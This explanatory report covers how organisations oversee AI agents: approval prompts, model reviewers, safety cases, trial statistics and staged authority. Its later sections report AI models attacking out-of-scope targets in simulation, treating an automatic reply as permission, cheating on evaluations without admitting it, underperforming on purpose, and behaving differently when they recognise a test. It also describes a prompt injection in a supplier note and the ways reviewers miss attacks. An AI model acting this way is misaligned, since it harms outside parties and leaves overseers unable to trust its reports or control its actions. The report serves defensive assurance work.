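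Irreversible actions seem rarer in Claude's wider use than in this calculation. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls itself, and nearly half of them came from software work. A procurement agent, which pays and writes to suppliers, would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

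### Should a person always be involved?

MeriTalk (2026) reported that two US officials disagreed at a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 about whether a person must always be involved when agencies use AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, cited cutbacks and limited contract support, and questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step as they use more AI. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

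The calculation supports Rojas on approving every step. An agency with ten agents as busy as the procurement agent would need 1,000 minutes of review a day, which is full-time work for about two employees. The calculation also suggests that Phogat's rule is practical if "in the loop" means approving only irreversible actions, which would take 50 minutes a day for all ten agents. He emphasised keeping personal and law enforcement information inside agency networks, and a leak of that information is irreversible.

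Rojas's alternative also needs staff, because someone has to read the monitoring software's alarms and be able to act on them. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". Some organisations are not free to choose, because laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of certain systems.

### Sandboxes and approval by kind of risk

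The most obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when they need to act outside it. In such a sandbox, the procurement agent could match invoices against a copy of the accounts without asking for approval.

This assumes that the sandbox holds, that harm happens only outside it, and that most of the work can stay inside. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox suits programming better than procurement, where the useful result is a payment to someone else's bank account.

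An organisation can instead sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether it could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval.

The safeguard then depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan built software in which a language model sorted tools into categories, such as spending or deleting, based on their names and descriptions. When a rule prohibited a whole category, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. All of these tools had honest descriptions, so the software might miss a larger share of tools with misleading ones.

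People also have to be willing to make rules. In the main part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence before supervising an agent through a simulated day. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which mostly put off the decision. Requests fell from 18 to about 11, but participants blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, compared with 59.6% when they had to approve or reject every action. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a participant approved them when asked.

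So fewer requests don't automatically lead to closer attention. But Yan's participants received no better information and no extra time for each decision, so the result isn't a fair test of the 20 approvals in the sum. An organisation that cuts 400 requests to 20 should spend some of the 95 minutes it saves on reviewing those 20 properly.

### A second model as reviewer

An organisation can have another AI model, rather than a person, review each of an agent's actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

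1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse.
2. A reviewing model gives a quick yes or no on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it says block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still says block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

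Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions it blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions it missed (52 real ones) | Attempts to leak data it missed (1,000 synthetic ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is "overeager" if the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Because the sample included only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

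The extra reasoning makes the product less annoying but causes more misses. A procurement department might prefer to skip it and have a person review everything the quick answer blocks. At a rate of 8.5%, that would be 34 of the 400 daily actions, or about 9 minutes of review at 15 seconds each. These rates come from programming, however, and might not hold for invoices.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. As a result, the reviewer often can't tell where a value came from. If it saw a request to pay £312 to a certain account, it wouldn't know whether the agent had copied the account number from the supplier register or from a forged invoice.

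In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, the reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

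All of these figures come from a company promoting its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. It shows that a model can do better than an inattentive person, though not that it does better than a careful one. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Two-person approval

Banks and finance departments often require two people to release a large payment. If each person independently catches 60% of harmful requests, both miss 16%, and the number of harmful actions approved in the earlier calculation falls from 40 a year to 16. Reviewing time doubles to 200 minutes a day, which is a good reason to require a second approval only for a few large payments.

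The calculation holds only if the two officers make mistakes independently. Two officers who look at the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. It would help if the second officer recorded her decision before seeing the first one's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation when they have to decide before seeing it.

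A person and a model who must both approve an action can still miss most of the dangerous actions that the model alone would miss. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for high stakes. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, which uses a model to approve commands, allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person needs more time or better information than those testers had to add much protection.

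### Whether the request describes the action truthfully

A reviewer usually decides whether to approve an action by reading a description of it. If the agent writes that description, an agent that has misunderstood its task, or that an attacker has taken over, controls what the reviewer sees. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions. A second approver who reads the same description does not protect against this. A sandbox is less exposed to the problem because it responds to what the agent tries to do.

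A request for approval may describe an action accurately and still leave out what the reviewer needs to know. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all correct, and the reviewer cannot tell from the request that the file contains details the user wanted to keep private.

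The proposed solution is monitoring software that records what the agent does and which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's description of its actions. When the user is asked to approve an action, the software shows their original instruction, the exact action, and a sentence explaining how the two are connected. In this example, the sentence says that the attachment was built from the full invoice rows. The software also ties the approval to those details, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

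In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays. Those with a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. With the new display, which organised the same facts as the log around the consequence, the figure was 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from organising them could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% with the plain prompt to 85.8%.

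The monitor can display the connection only if it detects it. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The monitor also depends on a clear instruction from the user, since "send only the totals" is easier to check than "be sensible with the invoices".

The company's own software can compare the account number in an agent's payment request with the one in the supplier register and refuse the payment if they differ, so a finance officer doesn't need to check the numbers. The officer's time is better spent on questions the software can't settle by comparison, such as whether the company wants to do business with a supplier it has never paid before.

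## Assurance: the evidence that would justify authority

The company would like the agent to pay hundreds of ordinary invoices a month without anyone checking them, except for first payments to new suppliers. Before it allows this, it needs assurance: confidence, justified by evidence others can examine, that the agent will behave acceptably in this particular use.

Testing provides some of the evidence, but people still have to decide how much evidence is enough and which uses it supports. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product met a standard on a certain date. A developer's promise that its model is safe contains no evidence that others can examine. Even with a 98% benchmark score, a certificate and a letter from the vendor's chief executive, the company's finance director still wouldn't know how often the agent would pay a forged invoice.

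*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticises existing agent tests for producing generic scores. An employer needs evidence that an agent follows the employer's own rules, such as a lender's cap on borrowers' debt-to-income ratios. Tests of what a model writes are an especially poor guide to what it does. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which sixteen popular agents scored 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. Current agents would probably score higher, but the gap is a good reason to test actions directly.

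### A safety case for paying invoices

Engineers often present assurance as a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties such a case to the setting in which a developer trains or deploys the system, so a case for one use doesn't carry over to another. A safety case makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, gives evidence for each, and states the conditions under which the case remains valid. A short safety case for the procurement agent might look like this.

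| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From March to August, the agent can pay registered suppliers without approval, up to $2,000 an invoice and $20,000 a day. Fewer than 1 payment in 400 will be wrong. |
| Argument | (a) The bank refuses payments that exceed the limits or go to an unregistered account. (b) The agent can't change the limits or the supplier register. (c) Within the limits, the agent makes fewer than 1 wrong payment in 400. |
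| Evidence | For (a), a log of 50 forbidden payments that testers requested and the bank refused. For (b), a list of the agent's permissions and a report from testers who tried to get around them. For (c), 1,200 past invoices that the agent handled without a wrong payment, and a separate set of forgeries that it rejected. |
| Conditions of validity | The case lapses if the vendor changes the model, if anyone gives the agent a new tool, if the mix of suppliers changes, or if the agent makes more than five wrong payments in a month. It expires on 31 August. |

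One wrong payment in 400 is the break-even rate for payments capped at $2,000. The limit of five wrong payments allows for bad luck. An agent that pays 1,000 invoices a month with an error rate of 1 in 400 will average 2.5 wrong payments a month and exceed five in about one month out of 24.

Writing the case down lets a sceptic challenge each part of it. They can ask whether the testers tried splitting a large payment into several small ones, or whether anyone counted the suppliers the agent failed to pay. The finance director can also see that the case doesn't cover whether the goods arrived, which a benchmark score wouldn't show.

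### From oil platforms to AI models

In 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues cite research that found six UK industries using the method. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) draws on work about nuclear power, aviation and air traffic control.

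A safety case can also fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. As a partial remedy for AI, Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, with someone assigned to argue that the system is dangerous.

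Their paper adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. A developer would go through six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the models, and where it will operate.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as who has access.
4. Divide the system into parts.
5. Show that no single part is likely to cause one of those outcomes.
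6. Show the same for the parts acting together.

The sixth step should catch arrangements like the one where a procurement agent writes the delivery note that an approval agent relies on. The developer would estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period and compare it with a threshold, such as 0.1%. Worse outcomes would have lower thresholds. Auditors would keep checking the case and revoke approval if it no longer held.

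AISI began sketching safety cases in August 2024. That November, it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber skills, and in May 2025 it published an example covering safeguards against misuse. Most of its posts in 2026 report tests and security incidents, which could serve as evidence in a safety case. Developers' publications are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many results, arranged by topic, but customers must work out which results a particular use depends on. OpenAI has also proposed requiring safety cases for training runs.

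Progress may be slow because it is harder to argue that an AI model is safe than that an oil platform is. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't provide the systematic assurance that safety-critical uses require.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds. Each could apply to the procurement agent.

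| Argument | What it claims | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't do the harm in any realistic setting | The agent isn't skilled enough to break into the bank's computers | A more capable model |
| Control | It couldn't do the harm with the existing safeguards around it | The bank refuses payments above $2,000 | A way around the safeguard |
| Trustworthiness | It could do the harm but won't | The agent checks every invoice against an order, even when nobody is watching | Conditions in which it behaves differently |
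| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | An AI auditor studies the agent and approves it | An adviser that is wrong or can't be trusted |

They expect developers to rely on these roughly in order as models improve. To make an inability argument, testers work out how a model could cause a particular harm, design tasks it would have to be able to do first, and train it to do them as well as it can. If it still fails, it probably can't cause the harm either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would use this kind of argument because its methods were relatively well established.

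Inability arguments can stop holding when a model is upgraded. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A company's argument that its agent lacked the skill to break into such a network would have stopped being true when the vendor upgraded the agent from Sol to Astra.

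AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. But switching off the safeguards was fair for testing an inability argument, which has to hold without them.

Another weakness of tests as evidence of inability is that they establish only a minimum for what a model can do, when the argument requires a maximum. AISI said that more money, better surrounding software or a human guide could each have improved the results. A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so undetected.

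Control arguments last longer, because a company can strengthen a safeguard when it adopts a stronger model. They still depend on testers being skilled enough to find the best attacks the system could carry out. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that it becomes hard to claim testers have done this once the system is as capable as human experts. It concludes that safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will have to rely on trustworthiness. That conclusion is more convincing for AI systems that manipulate people, the paper's own subject, than for payments, because an agent that might persuade a finance officer to do something foolish still can't persuade a bank's computer to raise a limit.

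The methods for arguing that an AI system is trustworthy are less mature. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned that the stakes will also be higher by the time developers need these arguments.

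### What a clean trial shows

Even the modest case for the procurement agent depends partly on the agent being trustworthy. The bank can stop a $3,000 payment, but only the agent's conduct keeps the agent from paying a $300 invoice twice. Part (c) of the argument rests on 1,200 trials without a wrong payment, a number that comes from a short calculation.

Suppose the agent gets each payment wrong with probability *p*, and the payments are independent. The chance of *n* correct payments in a row is

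(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the company can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When the failure rate *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so after *n* trials with no failures, *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

To show a mistake rate below 1 in 400, the company needs about 1,200 clean trials. For uncapped payments, where a mistake costs $40,000 and the break-even rate is 1 in 8,000, it needs about 24,000. At 1,000 invoices a month, the first set of trials takes five weeks and the second takes two years, by which time the vendor will almost certainly have replaced the model. Since the break-even rate is $5 divided by the cap, the company needs 0.6 clean trials for every dollar of the cap.

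After one failure, the limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, so one wrong payment in 1,200 supports a rate of only 1 in 250. The company could still support a rate of 1 in 400 by continuing to about 1,900 trials with no more failures. If it fixes the agent, it can't count the earlier successes, because they belong to a different agent. It also shouldn't test too many agents. An agent that gets exactly 1 in 400 payments wrong has a 5% chance of completing 1,200 without an error, so if twenty such agents take the trial, at least one will probably pass.

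### When the calculation misleads

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the work, don't depend on each other and don't involve an opponent. All three assumptions can fail for invoices.

Conditions change whenever the vendor updates the model or a supplier redesigns its invoices. The mix of invoices also matters. If 1 invoice in 1,000 is a forgery, a trial of 1,200 will contain about one, and a clean record shows almost nothing about how the agent handles forgeries. The company can test forgeries separately. If the agent rejects all 300 forgeries in a test, its miss rate is below about 1%. With 1 forgery per 1,000 invoices, forgeries would then cause fewer than about 1 wrong payment per 100,000 invoices. A few hundred trials with forgeries can therefore provide evidence that many thousands of ordinary trials would not, provided that real forgeries resemble the ones tested.

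A large trial can provide much less evidence than its size suggests if its cases are not independent. Suppose the 1,200 invoices come from 40 suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent either reads a template correctly every time or never does. The company then has only 40 independent tests, and can claim only that the agent misreads fewer than about 1 template in 13.

The inference is least reliable against an opponent, because a forger doesn't draw invoices at random. He can try different forgeries until one works and then send it repeatedly, and he can practise on his own copy of the same commercial agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in an internal test of prompt injection, up from 96.23%. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the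 time. The safety case therefore puts the account number and the payment limit under the bank's control and relies on trials only for mistakes within those limits.

### Whether agents stay within their scope

An agent's scope is what its principal has authorised it to act on. In July 2026, some of AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) recreated that kind of situation in simulation, where no action could reach a real target. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on, so it also harms an outside party.

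An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. Each gave the tested model a difficult security challenge and named the systems it could attack. In the scenarios, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of these attempts, as if the model had already been working for hours. A second model simulated the results of every action. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate software that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

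The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

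Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, Astra attacked an outside target in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Even zero attacks in 49 runs would have shown only that the rate was below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

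Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. Each time, it received the same automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A procurement agent that asks about a doubtful payment and gets an out-of-office reply could make the same mistake. Approval therefore has to go directly to the enforcement point, because if it arrives as text, the agent decides what it means.

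OpenAI's own results seem to show the opposite. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI simulated everyday work, while AISI wrote scenarios to tempt a model that was stuck. Neither test measured how often an agent would fail when paying invoices, but if the agent often runs into missing documents and locked folders, its work is more like AISI's scenarios than an average over easy tasks would suggest.

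Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card described them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up to its own incident, found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When models held back, their reasoning sometimes described an attack as harmful or out of scope and sometimes described practical obstacles. Only the first kind of restraint supports a trustworthiness argument, because a more capable model may overcome the obstacles.

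Smaller violations are common too. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat by doing something out of scope or against the rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, so a company can't use an agent's statement that it checked the purchase order as evidence that it did.

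### Models that recognise a test

All of these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Researchers have since tried to make tests more realistic, with partial success. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. AISI found no sabotage in these tests, but the models could still reliably distinguish them from ordinary use when prompted to. AISI later tested whether newer models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about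 the results because models were increasingly aware of being tested and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the supply-chain simulations, Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target wasn't real. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have raised its attack rate. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its reasons for suspecting a simulation were false. In one case, it counted 63 characters in a string that had 64 and concluded that the string was artificial. An agent willing to attack because it believes its target isn't real could make the same mistake in a real company.

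Evaluation awareness may become harder to measure. Researchers often look for it in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If future models mention tests less often, they may be less aware of being tested, or they may just be writing about it less.

How much this matters depends on whether the company fears clerical mistakes or deliberate misconduct. An agent that misreads a smudged digit will probably misread it in a trial too, so 1,200 clean trials remain good evidence against clerical mistakes. They are much weaker evidence against deliberate misconduct, because an agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking could pass every one.

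### Other sources of evidence

Instead of running a test, the company can have the agent draft payments for live invoices while staff pay them as before, and then compare the two. The invoices contain nothing artificial for the agent to notice, although it might notice that its payments never go out. The main drawback is that ordinary work contains few of the rare cases that matter most, and people get hurt when those cases occur in real use. AISI found simulations based on past incidents valuable for assessing models, but according to Help Net Security, it also said that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

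Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might one day overcome the problem of models that behave well only in tests. If researchers could tell from those workings whether a model recognised a test, or whether it represented its own action as harmful, they wouldn't have to trust what it wrote. Clymer and colleagues discuss arguments of this kind, but say that making them will probably require fundamental research advances. A procurement department also has no access to a commercial model's internals, so it would have to rely on the developer or an outside expert.

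Independent testers can already do useful work. AISI, which had no product to sell, tested Astra without its classifiers and with full access to its reasoning. But Souly and colleagues looked for one kind of misconduct in a limited number of scenarios, and say they are very unlikely to have found every kind. Independent testing can therefore refute a safety case more easily than it can complete one. For example, a month in which an agent pays no forged invoices doesn't prove that it never will, but a single such payment would disprove that claim.

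### When the case isn't good enough

If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the company should withhold the authority. Advocates of faster adoption could fairly object that no safety argument is perfect, so a rule this strict would keep agents out of useful work indefinitely.

If the company has only 180 clean trials, it can make a smaller claim and begin with a $300 cap on payments. Staff then handle the larger invoices, and that expense gives the company a reason to collect more evidence.

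Some permissions are harder to limit. If the agent can give other agents access to the accounts, one bad decision could expose all of them, and even a long record of correctly paid invoices doesn't show that it would grant access wisely. A person should keep that permission unless the company can reliably limit what the agent may grant or make a separate case for trusting its judgement.

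## Staged trust: widening and withdrawing authority

Staged trust means granting an AI system authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before, and withdrawing that authority when the evidence no longer supports it. For example, a company that starts its procurement agent on a $300 spending cap will want to raise the cap if the agent does well.

A one-off approval has no later steps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at deployment. Growing used to a system can look more like staged trust, because authority does rise over time. Experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new ones, but hundreds of uneventful sessions that nobody checked closely are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The company can tell the difference by asking whether anything that happened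 in the period could have led it to reduce the agent's authority. If staff never checked for wrong payments, the company could not have found a reason to do so.

### Three scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design choice, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still consults its user before every step.

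*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of five Allowed Autonomy Levels, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, that runs from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"). Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets an upper limit, and then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

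The third scale comes from *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a September 2026 FedScoop opinion article by Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI. He proposes that US agencies distinguish between advisory systems, bounded agents that take reversible actions, and consequential agents. His proposal is not government policy.

The procurement agent would fit the three scales roughly as follows.

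| What the agent does | Clerk's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed level (Zheng and colleagues) | Step on the ladder (FedScoop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the total on one invoice when the clerk asks | Operator | A1 | Advisory |
| Matches invoices with orders and recommends payments, which the clerk makes | Collaborator | A2 | Advisory |
| Works through the invoices, asks about doubtful ones, and queues payments that the clerk can cancel until five o'clock | Consultant | A3 | Bounded |
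| Pays registered suppliers up to a cap and asks only about new suppliers | Approver | A4 | Consequential |
| Pays anyone the company's policy allows, while the clerk can only read the log or shut it down | Observer | A5 | Consequential |

An agent with a $300 cap and one with a $30,000 cap would both be in the fourth row, because the first two scales mostly measure how closely people supervise an agent. Feng and colleagues deliberately separate supervision from the tools an agent holds. Tsipursky's ladder gives more weight to what an agent can reach and change, but any payment that nobody reviews seems to belong on its top step. At that step, he would require independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, rapid revocation of credentials and a tested plan for incidents, which is excessive for an agent with a $300 cap.

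A level therefore needs a description of what the agent can do. Tsipursky suggests an "authority statement" that lists an agent's credentials, network reach, data access, right to run code and ability to communicate externally, along with the actions it can take without approval. For the agent in the fourth row, the statement might list one bank login that can pay registered suppliers up to $2,000, access to orders and invoices, no outgoing email and no right to run code. An official would then have to approve any addition.

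### Evidence for moving up or down

The company could agree in advance on what would justify each move.

| Step | Evidence for moving up | Evidence for moving back down |
|---|---|---|
| From reading invoices to recommending payments | It reads past invoices correctly across many suppliers' templates | It recommends payments that don't match their orders |
| From recommending to queueing payments | Its recommendations agree with careful staff decisions for several months, and staff have practised cancelling payments | The clerk lets planted errors through the queue |
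| From queueing to paying within a $2,000 cap | The bank refuses forbidden payments, and the agent completes 1,200 clean trials and rejects a set of forgeries | More than five wrong payments in a month, a new model, or any attempt to get around the cap |
| From paying within the cap to paying anyone the policy allows | It reliably distinguishes genuine new suppliers from convincing fakes | It pays a fake supplier |

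In the second row, the agent loses authority even if it is as accurate as before, because its authority to queue payments depended on the clerk's supervision and she has stopped catching errors.

The limit of five wrong payments quickly reveals a serious decline. If the agent's error rate rises from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100, it will average ten wrong payments a month on 1,000 invoices, with a 93% chance of exceeding the limit in the first month. Ten wrong payments could cost up to $20,000, so the company shouldn't wait until the end of the month to count them. The company also has to raise the limit if it handles more invoices, because at 4,000 a month, an agent that still makes one mistake in 400 will average ten wrong payments.

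Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that the company keeps one level below their capability limit. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out the whole job from a general goal (A4), but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year, and ExxonMobil keeps it at A2, where it only advises. Staff can check the first system's output against reliable records and reverse its repairs, but they often can't do either for the second, since they can't undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

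The engineering system could still gain authority for particular tasks that are reversible and that software can check. Extending its authority one task at a time seems better than extending it to all tasks at once, because success at finding documents is weak evidence that the system can choose the right pump.

### Autonomy certificates

A company that buys an agent may not be able to determine the agent's level of autonomy on its own. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. A government body, a non-profit or a private company could issue them.

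1. The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues only that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or a better case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where customers and other agents can read it.

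The certificate lapses if the agent's technical specification or environment changes, for example if the agent is given a tool that can edit a database. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though the issuer might process a minor update faster.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by having it attempt a set of tasks without help, then repeat them with a user who becomes steadily more involved until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. This test could expose an agent that only appears to wait for approval. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission. An agent that did the same during the test could finish its tasks with nobody present, so it wouldn't qualify as needing an approver.

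A certificate wouldn't establish that the certified level is safe for paying invoices. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none, if the user is willing to approve. They also leave open how to prevent a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Their procedure covers changes to the agent but has no rule for when an issuer should revoke the certificate of an unchanged agent that has behaved badly.

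### Recalculating authority as evidence changes

Conditions can change between certificates. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November 2026, describes software that would recalculate an agent's authority whenever a relevant condition changes. The method (ACCA for short) would work as follows for the procurement agent.

1. The finance director sets a ceiling of $2,000 an invoice. The software can't raise it, however good the evidence.
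2. The software checks whether each piece of evidence is valid and applicable. Valid evidence is genuine and hasn't expired. Applicable evidence comes from conditions that still hold. If the company buys a Brazilian firm, last spring's trial remains valid, but it doesn't apply to invoices in Portuguese.
3. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, such as "the agent gets fewer than 1 payment in 400 wrong".
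4. The company's policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which may be anything up to the ceiling.
5. Whenever that authority changes, the software gives it a new version number.
6. Each approved action carries the version number under which the agent obtained approval. If the number is out of date when the action is about to take effect, the enforcement point refuses it.

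Steps 1 to 4 amount to

current authority = *F*(ceiling, conditions, usable evidence, supported claims, policy) ≤ ceiling,

where *F* is the procedure that combines them.

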